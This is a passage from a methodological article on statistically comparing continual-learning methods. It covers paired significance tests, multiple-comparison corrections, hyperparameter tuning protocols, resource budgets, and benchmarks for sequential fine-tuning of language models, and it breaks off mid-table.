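4. Divide the average by the standard error. This gives t = 0.46.
5. Compare t with Student's distribution for 8 − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom. A significant result needs t beyond ±2.36, and 0.46 gives p = 0.66.

The t-test assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normally distributed. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns that normality matters when there are fewer than about 30 pairs, and that tests for normality have little power on small samples. Researchers therefore can't reliably check the normality assumption when the t-test most depends on it.

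Outliers can also distort the t-test. Suppose a method wins on eight orders by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 points. The t-test gives p = 0.09. If the last win had been by 1.0 point instead, t would be about 24 and p would be far below 0.001. The larger win raises the p-value because it increases the standard deviation more than the mean.

**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** replaces the size of each difference with its rank:

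1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. For GEM and TCL, 0.03 gets rank 1 and 3.94 gets rank 8.
2. Add up the ranks of the negative differences. These are −0.49 with rank 4 and −3.35 with rank 7, so the sum is 11. The positive ranks add up to 25.
3. Count how many of the 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning signs to the ranks make the smaller sum 11 or less. There are 98, so p = 98/256 = 0.38.

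An outlier can only get the top rank, so the 9.0-point win in the invented example does not distort the result. Demšar recommends this test for comparing two classifiers. When differences are exactly zero, Demšar splits their ranks between the two sums, dropping one zero if there is an odd number of them, while other researchers drop all zeros.

**The exact sign-flip test** keeps the actual sizes. It uses the fact that if two methods are interchangeable, swapping their names on any order gives data that were equally likely, and swapping the names flips the sign of the difference. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of software that edits code, sets it out like this for n differences:

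1. Compute the size of the average difference.
2. Recompute it for each of the 2ⁿ ways of giving the differences plus or minus signs.
3. The p-value is the share of these patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

For GEM and TCL, 140 of 256 patterns qualify, so p = 0.55. That study tried every pattern when there were 20 or fewer differences and drew 100,000 random patterns when there were 36.

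The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests don't assume a normal distribution, but both assume that the differences between two methods' scores are symmetric around zero if neither method is better. A method that is usually slightly ahead but occasionally collapses breaks this assumption, even if its average equals its competitor's. A significant result may then reflect this asymmetry rather than a difference in averages.

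The table applies the three tests to four pairs from *MedCL-Bench*.

| | Mean difference | Orders won | 95% t-interval | t-test p | Wilcoxon p | Sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM − TCL | 0.33 | 6 of 8 | −1.3 to 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Replay − L2 | 1.25 | 6 of 8 | −3.3 to 5.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Adapter − GEM | 1.63 | 7 of 8 | −0.2 to 3.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GEM − Replay | 10.51 | 8 of 8 | 8.5 to 12.6 | 0.000006 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

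The same leads are significant under all three tests, but for GEM and replay the t-test's p-value is less than a thousandth of either of the other two.

### The smallest p-value that an exact test can give

That gap arises because GEM beat replay on all eight orders, and a clean sweep gives the smallest p-value the exact tests can produce. Only two of the 256 sign patterns are as extreme as a sweep, all plus and all minus, so for n pairs the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. The Wilcoxon test has the same minimum. A sweep gives this p-value whether the winner leads by a tenth of a point or by fifty.

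| Pairs | Smallest p-value | Comparisons that a clean sweep can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 102 |

The last column shows how many comparisons a researcher can make and still be able to get a significant result at the 0.05 level after the correction for multiple comparisons explained below. With three or five orders, which many papers use, neither exact test can give a significant result.

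For this reason, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers with three seeds, reports the Wilcoxon test only for completeness and relies on the t-test, an interval for the difference and an effect size. This is reasonable, but with three pairs the t-test needs an average difference of about 2.5 standard deviations to reach significance, and three differences are too few to judge whether they are normally distributed.

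*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (Erden, 2026) compares a method that learns without replay to ten others. For each of ten seeds, every method saw the same stream of handwritten digits. Erden's method was more accurate than six of the ten on every seed, so the significance test gave p = 0.002 each time. Erden notes that with ten seeds the test can't distinguish a clearly better method from an overwhelmingly better one. The paper claims no significance for its multi-scale ablation because that used five seeds.

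### Comparing many methods at once

If two methods are equally good, a test at the 0.05 level still declares a difference about one time in twenty. Twenty independent comparisons between equally good methods would produce at least one false winner 64% of the time. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false winner below 5%:

1. Sort the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. If a result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.
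3. Go through the list in order and stop at the first value above 0.05. Only the comparisons before that point are significant.

*MedCL-Bench* applies this correction to sign-flip tests over its eight orders, and reports that Adapter and TCL outperform replay but L2 does not. Adapter and TCL each beat replay on all eight orders, so their uncorrected p-values are both 0.0078. Correcting for the three comparisons gives 3 × 0.0078 = 0.023, which is significant.

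With eight orders, the smallest corrected p-value for seven comparisons would be 7 × 0.0078 = 0.055, so none could be significant at the 0.05 level. Testing every entry in a results table can therefore hide consistent differences. Replay scores either above or below nine of the other ten strategies on all eight orders, but correcting for ten comparisons raises each of those nine p-values to 0.078. Among the 55 pairs of the eleven strategies, 45 have one strategy that wins on every order, yet Holm's correction over all 55 gives each of those 45 a p-value of 0.43. That would suggest that the benchmark had not shown that joint training beats unprotected fine-tuning, although joint training leads by 48 points on average.

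The problem is that there are too few orders. Nine would be enough for ten comparisons, and twelve for all 55. In Erden's study, with ten seeds, eight of the ten comparisons stay significant after Holm's correction, including one in which a method that replays 80 stored images beats Erden's method.

A remedy that takes less computation is to choose a few comparisons before running the experiments, such as the new method against its two strongest competitors. The t-test also avoids the limit. Its p-value for GEM and replay stays near 0.0003 even after correction for 55 pairs, but that value depends on the extreme tails of a normal distribution, and eight differences are too few to confirm that the tails are normal. For comparing several methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all methods within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance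 would allow, followed by further tests to find which methods differ.

Uncorrected p-values are still common. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), on systems that learn a series of control tasks by trial and error, uses exact sign-flip tests over seven shared seeds to compare several methods on several metrics and benchmarks. It states that its p-values are unadjusted. One of them is 0.016, for a comparison in which the paper's own method transferred less to new tasks than learning from scratch did. This is the smallest value possible with seven seeds, and it would not remain significant after correction for four or more comparisons.

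### Counting the same evidence several times

All three tests assume that the differences are independent. Ten seeds run on one task order give ten differences that are not independent, because any advantage the order gives one method affects all ten.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average over all orders, but the gap between them varies across orders with a standard deviation of 2 points. Seed noise adds a standard deviation of 1 point to each measured difference. With ten seeds on one order, the estimated standard error is about 0.3 points, so any gap above roughly 0.7 points is significant in a t-test. On a random order, this happens about seven times in ten instead of one in twenty, and using more seeds raises that rate.

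In the *MedCL-Bench* table, replay leads L2 by 7.8 points on order 4 and trails it by 9 points on order 8. Some of that difference is training noise. But if the gaps mostly reflect the orders, two researchers who each ran ten seeds, one on order 4 and the other on order 8, would report highly significant results in opposite directions. *TASSO* led its closest competitor in all seven runs, but those runs used a single task sequence, so the lead may not hold for other orders.

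The simplest remedy is again to average the seeds within each order first. The sign-flip test can also handle such groups directly. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on setting up software, has 14 families of related tasks. It flips the signs within a family together, so that related results don't count as separate evidence. In continual learning, the test can likewise flip all seeds of one order together.

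A comparison is harder to judge when it treats the tasks within one run as the independent units. *GRAFT* (2026), which reuses small trained modules for new tasks, ran each configuration once and tested the change in accuracy on ten text tasks. It dropped one task whose change was exactly zero, and a Wilcoxon test on the other nine gave p = 0.0195. The 95% interval for the average gain was 0.11 to 2.23 points.

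That design has some justification, because each task in *GRAFT* has its own module and test set. In most continual learners, all tasks share one network, so an unlucky stretch of training lowers accuracy on several tasks at once. A test over tasks also measures something different, which is whether the gain would extend to other tasks of the same kind. Results from one order can't show whether the gain depends on the sequence. When *GRAFT* repeated the experiment under four orders, the change on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, was +1.0, +1.8, −0.2 and −1.6 points. The paper notes that these gaps include ordinary training variation.

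A significance test over test images can't replace one over training runs. McNemar's test compares two trained networks using only the images that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that, of 10,000 test images, only network X is right on 300 and only network Y is right on 240. The test gives p = 0.01 for a gap of 0.6 points. This is good evidence that X would beat Y on more images of the same kind, but it tells us little about the methods that trained them, because retraining both networks might easily shift the gap by a point. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* uses McNemar's test alongside its tests over seeds and calls images the unit with higher power, but that is true only when comparing the networks already trained.

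### Overlapping error bars

Readers often check whether two methods' error bars overlap, which can miss significant differences. Suppose both averages have a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals each extend 1.96s from the average, so they overlap until the averages are 3.92s apart. A direct test of two independent averages finds a significant difference once the gap reaches 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. With paired runs whose scores have a correlation of 0.675, the threshold falls to 1.58s, where the intervals still overlap heavily.

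The figure 0.675 comes from Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*. They studied few-shot learning, in which a model learns to classify images from a handful of examples. Researchers average the model's accuracy over many small random tasks, and a task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the others. Across 135 comparisons of models and methods on nine datasets, checking whether the intervals overlapped gave a conclusive result in 57. Paired tests on the same tasks gave one in 94, and never contradicted a conclusive result from the overlap check.

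Bars of ±1 standard error lead to the opposite mistake, because they stop overlapping once the averages differ by only 2s. For independent averages, this difference gives p = 0.16, so a gap between the bars isn't by itself evidence of a real difference. The simplest fix is to plot the differences between methods, with an interval for each.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Continual-learning experiments produce many metrics, including final accuracy, average incremental accuracy, forgetting, and backward and forward transfer. If two methods are equally good, testing ten independent metrics at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

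In the driving study, each of the four methods had the lowest current-task distance error on some task orders, but the leader beat the runner-up by more than the typical spread between reruns in only four of the 24 orders. Different methods also led on backward transfer and on final distance error. Researchers who chose the order and metric after seeing the results could have presented any of the four methods as the best.

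Researchers can avoid this by naming one primary metric before the experiment and counting any other metric they test as a further comparison in Holm's correction. They can still report other metrics descriptively, without claiming significance. Erden, for example, reports final accuracy even though the paper's method doesn't beat every competitor on it, and shows retention separately.

### A non-significant result doesn't mean the methods are equal

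A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two methods are equally good, or that the experiment was too small to show a difference. The interval for the difference helps to tell these cases apart. For GEM and TCL, the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 2.0 points, so a large gap between their averages is unlikely. For replay and L2, it runs from −3.3 to 5.8. Based on the eight orders, replay could be nearly 6 points better than L2 or over 3 points worse, so the lack of a significant difference is very weak evidence that the two are equally good.

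Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared strategies that AI agents can use to search for good machine-learning programs. The largest gap between two strategies was 2.71 percentile points, with a paired interval from −1.44 to 6.60. They correctly conclude that no strategy provides a significant advantage, but the data don't rule out an advantage of 6 points.

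Showing that two methods are equivalent takes a different test. Before the experiment, researchers choose the largest difference they consider unimportant. Afterward, they check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one against each end of the margin. The 90% interval for GEM and TCL is −1.0 to 1.7 points. This shows equivalence to within 2 points on average, but doesn't show it to within 1 point. Methods that are equivalent on average can still differ a lot on a single order, and these two differed by 3.9 points on order 8.

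Erden's results show that a finding of no difference can depend heavily on the conditions of the experiment. When every digit recurred twenty times, Erden's method scored 87.4% and synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty, scored 87.9% (p = 0.82). When the same data arrived with each digit in a single long block, Erden's method scored 66.1% and synaptic intelligence 10.4%, about chance.

### Reporting the size of the difference

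The most useful summary is the average difference in accuracy points with its interval, plus the number of orders that each method won, for example "GEM beat replay by 10.5 points (95% interval 8.5 to 12.6), winning on all 8 orders". A p-value alone, such as "p < 0.01", doesn't show that a difference matters, since with enough orders a gap of a tenth of a point becomes significant.

Some papers also report a standardised effect size, which for paired data is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This ratio is 4.3 for GEM over replay, 0.23 for replay over L2 and 0.16 for GEM over TCL. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* reports Hedges' g, a ratio of this kind with a correction for small samples. The ratio shows how consistent the difference between two methods is, but averaging more seeds per order raises it without making either method better, so it can't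 replace the difference in points.

### How many orders a comparison needs

A power analysis calculates the sample size before the main experiment. For a paired t-test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 0.05 level, the number of orders is approximately

n = 7.85 × (s/δ)² + 2

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the threshold for significance with the margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. The added 2 is a rough allowance for estimating s from the data.

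A researcher needs about 10 task orders to detect a 2-point difference between GEM and TCL (s = 2.0) and about 60 to detect the same difference between replay and L2 (s = 5.4). With eight orders, the true difference must be about 2.3 points for GEM and TCL, or 6.3 points for replay and L2, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The estimate of s should come from a pilot experiment or a published table of results per order, and δ should be the smallest difference that would change someone's choice of method. A common error is to set δ to the difference just observed. For example, GEM led TCL by 0.33 points. If that were exactly the true difference, confirming it would take about 290 orders, but the true difference could just as well be zero, and few people would choose a method for a third of a point.

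### Orders of one dataset and claims about others

Averaging over more task orders gives a more precise estimate for the dataset they come from, but not for other datasets. Lafargue and colleagues draw the same distinction for few-shot learning, where the usual practice is to draw hundreds of tasks repeatedly from one collection of images. This gives a narrow confidence interval for that collection. On a set of 840 photographs of textures, one method's interval was ±0.5 points when images could appear in many tasks and ±4.5 when each image could appear in only one. The wider interval applies to new images of the same kind. On a dataset of traffic signs, a method that was significantly better under the usual practice was significantly worse in a paired test on tasks that shared no images.

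To claim that a method is better across datasets, researchers need to treat each dataset as one observation. In Demšar's approach, the sample size is the number of datasets, no matter how many runs each one gets. In continual learning, this means averaging the paired differences over all orders and seeds of each dataset, then applying the Wilcoxon test to these averages. The Wilcoxon test suits this better than the t-test because it uses ranks, and a 2-point gain may mean different things on a dataset where methods score 95% and on one where they score 40%. This problem doesn't arise when comparing results across orders of the same tasks.

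*Balanced Gradient Sample Retrieval for Enhanced Knowledge Retention in Proxy-based Continual Learning* (2024) takes this approach, testing a way of choosing stored examples on six datasets. With six datasets, the Wilcoxon test can reach significance at the 0.05 level only if the method wins on all of them, and with fewer it cannot reach that level at all. Benchmarks tend to resemble each other, and researchers rarely choose them at random, so even winning on all six supports a claim only about similar datasets.

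Changing the model can affect a comparison between methods as much as changing the data. With T5-base, GEM beat replay on all eight task orders of *MedCL-Bench*. The researchers repeated one of those orders with Qwen-0.6B, a small language model of a different design, and trained for half as long. With Qwen-0.6B, GEM did worse than replay, and its final accuracy was 38%, compared with 69% with T5-base after the same shortened training.

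## How should hyperparameters be chosen before the averages are compared?

Researchers should choose hyperparameters on data that the comparison will not score, and give every method the same tuning effort. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the strength of a penalty or the number of passes over the data. In most continual-learning papers, researchers run the whole task sequence with many settings and keep the best, which can favour some methods before any averaging begins.

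### What tuning on the whole sequence gives away

Researchers usually train through all T tasks with each candidate setting and measure final accuracy on validation images held out from training. They then train on the same sequence again with the best setting to get the reported score.

A real continual learner could not tune its hyperparameters this way. In the opening example, the second hospital cannot rerun the first hospital's training with a different learning rate. The scored run follows the rule against revisiting old tasks, but tuning involves retraining on those tasks dozens of times.

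The procedure also fits the settings to the sequence that it then scores. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) lists well-known papers that choose settings on the test images instead of validation images. This inflates the score even when all of a method's settings are equally good. If their scores differ only by training noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 settings will score about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 90 about 2.5 points. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this inflation, but the settings are still fitted to those particular tasks.

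Leaving hyperparameters at their defaults can make a method look much worse than it is. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, ran five replay methods with default settings on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. iCaRL scored 11.5% with the defaults and 54.3% after tuning, and plain replay scored 35.4% and 51.0%. A researcher who tunes a new method but runs the old ones on defaults can therefore report a large lead even if the new method is no better.

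Some researchers still tune hyperparameters on the benchmark used for scoring. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) tunes separately for every combination of dataset, split and method, because splits into 10 and 100 tasks probably need very different settings. It doesn't use the test images to choose settings, but each method is still tuned for the split on which it is evaluated.

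### Tuning on one scenario and scoring on another

Cha and Cho separate the two jobs:

1. Take two datasets, or two sets of classes from one dataset, and divide both into the same number of tasks with the same number of classes each.
2. For each method, draw 30 random combinations of settings from ranges that include the published values.
3. Train every combination on five class orders of the first dataset and average the scores.
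4. Keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either number is low.
5. Train with that combination on five class orders of the second dataset and report the average.

They applied this to nine methods that train from scratch and six that start from a pretrained network, in about 8,000 runs. Some pairs of datasets were similar (two halves of CIFAR-100's classes) and others were not (bird photographs and renditions of objects). The table gives results, in percent, for ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes each. "Published" means the settings in a widely used software library. The new classes were not used for tuning.

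| Method | Final accuracy, published settings | Final accuracy, tuned | Final accuracy, new classes | Average incremental accuracy, tuned | Average incremental accuracy, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 41.2 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| BiC (2019) | 39.6 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| WA (2020) | 53.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| PODNet (2020) | 46.7 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
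| DER (2021) | 62.0 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| MEMO (2022) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

Cha and Cho conclude that the usual practice overstates the performance of most leading methods, especially the most recent ones. FOSTER's results support this on average incremental accuracy, where it ranked second on the tuning classes but fell behind WA, BiC and PODNet on the new ones. MEMO also fell behind those three, but by less than the typical spread between class orders. On final accuracy, FOSTER and MEMO stayed ahead of all three older methods. In this experiment, support for the claim about recent methods therefore depends on the metric.

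The second column is stronger evidence against existing comparisons. Tuning raised BiC by almost 15 points and PODNet by almost 9. FOSTER led BiC by 21 points with published settings and by 4 when both methods were tuned. Much of the apparent progress between 2019 and 2022 came from running the older method with poor settings.

The search may also have put the newer methods at a disadvantage. Cha and Cho's ranges allow about 5,000 combinations of settings for replay and about 50 million for FOSTER, but the search sampled 30 for each. For FOSTER and MEMO, the published settings score slightly higher than the tuned ones on the search's criterion. Of the nine methods, the table omits iCaRL, which stayed below plain replay in final accuracy, and BEEF, whose training broke down under some class orders even with published settings.

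The evidence for overstatement is clearer among methods that use pretrained models. EASE, which adds small trained modules for each task, did about as well as RanPAC when Cha and Cho tuned and tested both on the same bird classes. The next table shows final accuracy after ten tasks, on classes that were not used for tuning.

| | Renditions, tuned on renditions | Renditions, tuned on birds | Birds, tuned on birds | Birds, tuned on renditions |
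|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.4 | 70.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| RanPAC | 80.7 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| EASE | 78.3 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 79.7 |

EASE's accuracy on the renditions dataset drops 15 points when its hyperparameters are chosen on the bird dataset, while RanPAC's hardly changes. But with hyperparameters chosen on the renditions dataset and 20 tasks, RanPAC's final accuracy on a third dataset averaged 38.5% over five task orders, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so it must have been very low on some orders.

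A loss of this kind reflects both the method's sensitivity to its settings and tuning data that were a poor guide to which settings would work. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that the best learning rate for a pretrained network differed twentyfold across six datasets, and rejects tuning on a separate dataset for that reason. The study concerns few-shot learning rather than continual learning, but the same objection applies to Cha and Cho's dissimilar pairs.

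### Tuning on the first task only

Lee and colleagues start from what a practitioner has at the time. They compared five ways to choose settings:

- End-of-sequence tuning is the usual procedure.
- First-task tuning tries every setting on the first task and keeps the best one for the rest.
- Current-task tuning searches again on each new task, using only that task's validation images.
- Seen-task tuning from memory also searches on each task, but adds images from the replay store to the validation set.
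- Seen-task tuning from saved validation sets does the same with validation images kept from every earlier task.

First-task tuning takes far less compute than end-of-sequence tuning. With 90 settings and ten equal tasks, it requires about 100 single-task training runs, compared with over 900.

None of the five was consistently best. The table shows the change in class-incremental final accuracy, in points, when Lee and colleagues switched from end-of-sequence to first-task tuning. DER++ is an extension of dark experience replay and is unrelated to the DER in the earlier table. CORe50 contains objects filmed against different backgrounds.

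| Method | Settings tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 10 | +0.8 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| ER-ACE | 10 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| iCaRL | 10 | 0.0 | −1.7 | | −0.7 |
| ESMER | 30 | −2.8 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| DER++ | 90 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −5.8 | −3.9 |

The empty cell is for iCaRL on CORe50, where the paper repeats its CIFAR-100 numbers, apparently by mistake. The paper reports an average loss of 0.62 points in the class-incremental setting, but its tables give about 0.8. The loss was 0.91 points when the model was given the task identity, and 0.39 on sequences of 20 unequal tasks.

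These averages hide how the choice of tuning method affects individual continual learning methods. On CORe50, DER++ led ESMER by almost 7 points with end-of-sequence tuning but trailed it by 1 point with first-task tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, switching to first-task tuning moved DER++ from second place to fourth. Small changes mean little with three runs per result, but the drop for DER++ on CORe50 is about 3.5 standard errors.

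In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, Lee and colleagues recommended first-task tuning without qualification. In the revised version, which adds CORe50, they advise practitioners to use any realistic scheme and to choose by compute, and they call for benchmarks that can distinguish the schemes. They also warn that first-task tuning fails when the first task provides little information about the later ones.

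Tuning on the first task can't select the strength of a penalty that protects old tasks. The penalty does nothing during that task, so every strength gets the same validation score. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) tunes all of its methods on the first task, including elastic weight consolidation, whose main hyperparameter is the strength of such a penalty.

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) show this failure in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, on the first 1% of a ten-million-step run, then fixed the settings. Performance later collapsed in an environment that changed every 10,000 steps, even though tuning had covered ten of its about a thousand changes. It also collapsed in an environment that never changed. Results improved with longer tuning windows. Tuning on 1% of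 the run led to a learning rate ten times as high as tuning on all of it, probably because a high rate speeds up early learning and the damage it does appears only after the window ends.

A compromise is to tune on several early tasks and exclude them from the score. With at least two tuning tasks, the validation score can reflect forgetting. Mai and colleagues describe this approach for streams that a model may see only once. They allow repeated passes over the early tasks during tuning, but only a single pass over the scored ones. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) also tunes on the first few tasks.

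Other methods retune during the task sequence, without old data. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) first finds the best accuracy that training without protection against forgetting can reach on the new task, then uses it as a reference for choosing the penalty strength. This follows a framework in which protection starts strong and weakens until accuracy on the new task is acceptable. Researchers must still decide what accuracy is acceptable, and Cha and Cho object that this adds a hyperparameter.

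### Where the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the two studies arises because they ask different questions. Lee and colleagues measure how much accuracy one method loses when its user tunes it realistically, while Cha and Cho test whether a ranking of methods on one benchmark holds on another. The average loss can be small even when ranks change a lot, as DER++ shows. In both studies, a few sensitive methods account for most of the losses.

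Cha and Cho disagree with Lee and colleagues about whether end-of-sequence scores are seriously inflated, and neither study settles the question. In their ImageNet experiment, Cha and Cho did not tune the methods on the new classes, so the results do not show how much end-of-sequence tuning would have raised the scores there. The new classes were also easier, and most methods scored higher on them. Lee and colleagues measured the difference directly, but only for replay methods with at most three tuned settings, and the first task always came from the same dataset as the rest.

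One experiment could reconcile the two studies. It would tune the same methods, including sensitive ones such as FOSTER and EASE, separately on the scored sequence, on its first task, and on a different dataset, then run all three versions of each method on the same new class orders. The differences would show the inflation for each method. If the inflation is small for simple methods and large for those with many settings, both studies are right about the methods they tested.

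Until then, the choice depends on what data the user would have. Someone with a similar public dataset can follow Cha and Cho. Someone with only the incoming data should tune on the first few tasks, because forgetting can't be measured on the first task alone.

### Tuning and averaging over orders

Task orders used for tuning should not be reused for scoring. New orders of the same classes help only partly, because the settings were chosen using the same images, so it is better to tune on separate classes. Cha and Cho's version requires 150 tuning runs per method (30 settings on five orders), compared with 5 runs for the scores.

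Researchers who tune hyperparameters on the first task should tune again for every order, because the first task changes with the order. The spread across orders then includes the variation from tuning, as it should. Trying 30 settings for each of ten orders of ten tasks takes about as much training as 30 full runs. Tuning once and reusing the settings takes less training, but the error bar then leaves out this variation.

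Every method also needs the same tuning budget. Lee and colleagues tried 90 settings for DER++ and 10 for plain replay, which gave DER++ more chances to find a good one. *SLE-FNO* (2026) samples 32 settings for each training stage, using the same procedure for all methods. If each method gets 30 random draws, each has a 79% chance of trying at least one of its best 5% of combinations, however many combinations it has. But for a sensitive method, settings in the best 5% may still score far below the optimum, so it helps to plot the best validation score against the number of settings tried.

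Giving all methods the same hyperparameters can favor some methods over others. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) found that rankings change with the number of layers that training may modify. It kept the hyperparameters fixed as that number varied, and acknowledges that this may explain some of the changes.

*Self-Regression-Test* (2026), on AI agents that keep acquiring skills, chose its settings on one benchmark and kept them fixed for twelve combinations of benchmark and learning method. Choosing separately for each benchmark would have raised its main score by at most 0.4, from 72.9 to 73.3. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) likewise selects its settings on a single development scenario.

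### Buying accuracy with memory or compute

Two well-tuned methods may still use very different amounts of memory. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) calculates that 20,000 stored ImageNet images take about 3,010 megabytes. A ResNet-18, a common image network, has roughly 11 million weights and takes about 45 megabytes, about as much as 300 of those images.

In Cha and Cho's ImageNet experiment, every method stored 2,000 images, but DER also kept a copy of the network for every task. If the network is a ResNet-18, the nine extra copies after ten tasks take as much memory as about 2,700 images. Plain replay with the same total memory could store 4,700 images, which would probably narrow DER's 26-point lead over it. Cha and Cho also plot the number of weights and call DER inefficient by that measure. *LibContinual* (2025) converts images, features and saved networks into megabytes and holds every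 method to the same limit.

Compute needs a common unit too. *CLIMB* (2026), on learning from unlabelled images, counts backward passes, the part of training that works out how to change the weights:

backward passes = versions of each image × training steps × images per step

Suppose a stream has 50,000 images, the model uses two versions of each, and every step combines 10 new images with 10 replayed ones. One pass over the stream then takes 5,000 steps and 200,000 backward passes. A method without replay needs half as many backward passes, so with an equal budget it can go over the stream twice. *CLIMB* keeps the number of backward passes equal for all methods but one, which it includes only for reference because that method uses far more compute and its memory grows without limit.

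If giving every method the same resource limits is impractical, a table can report the resources each one used next to its accuracy. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, DyTox beats the paper's own method by about 3 points on CIFAR-100, but it uses 2.8 times the arithmetic, 2.1 times the graphics memory and a store of old images. A single row like this cannot show which method would be more accurate with fewer resources. Farquhar and Gal therefore recommended measuring how accuracy trades off against training time and memory, instead of reporting only the time taken by the most accurate version.

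### Farquhar and Gal's requirements today

In 2018, Farquhar and Gal set out five requirements for a fair test. They noted that no method based on weight penalties had performed well in a test that met all five.

| Requirement | Current practice |
|---|---|
| Later inputs resemble earlier ones enough to cause confusion | Met by splitting photographs into tasks, but not by scrambling the pixels of digits |
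| All tasks share one output layer | Met in class-incremental tests |
| The model is not told the task at test time | Met in class-incremental tests, but not in task-incremental ones |
| No unrestricted retraining on old tasks | Met by the scored run if the image store is limited, but broken by end-of-sequence tuning |
| More than two tasks | Met, usually with five to twenty |

Benchmarks have adopted Farquhar and Gal's further recommendations less consistently. Some recent benchmarks have a hundred tasks or blurred boundaries between tasks, and *CLIMB* and *LibContinual* limit compute and memory. Farquhar and Gal also wanted strict privacy guarantees, because even a small store of old data might break privacy law. Most of the comparisons here allow such a store, and limiting its size does not protect the people whose records are in it.

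## How is the protocol applied to large pretrained models?

Researchers usually fine-tune a language model on eight to fifteen text tasks in a row, under two or three fixed task orders. They report backward transfer and the final average score across all tasks. This average is harder to interpret than accuracy on image classes because the tasks use different scoring scales. It also leaves out the abilities the model already had before the first task.

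### Benchmarks and their fixed orders

Most of these experiments keep the original network frozen. LoRA, the most common method, learns a correction to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sequential LoRA, the usual baseline, keeps training the same thin matrices on each new task. Prompt tuning learns only a few vectors that go in front of the input.

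Three task sequences recur in recent papers:

- TRACE has eight tasks: science questions, statements by the US Federal Reserve, meeting summaries, German text simplification, Chinese stance detection, Python code completion and two sets of arithmetic problems.
- SuperNI, in the version used here, has fifteen tasks, three each of summarisation, dialogue, sentiment analysis, information extraction and question answering.
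- Long Sequence has fifteen tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as rating reviews or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

SuperNI tasks come with written instructions that identify the task to the model. The test therefore resembles task-incremental learning, and old tasks don't get harder as new ones are added.

Four recent papers use these sequences. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests EOUPCT, which has the original model generate text and then blocks updates that would disturb its behaviour on that text. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests SVC, which changes only selected directions in each weight matrix. *Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) tests a method that merges the LoRA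 corrections for all tasks into one. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (Tiwari and Ji, 2026) tests a method that keeps a separate prompt for each task and lets later tasks adjust the prompts of related earlier ones.

The table adds two papers from earlier sections for comparison.

| Paper | Task orders | Seeds | Error measure | What the numbers can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 3 | A different one for each order | None | A lead that holds under every order, but not the size of the order effect |
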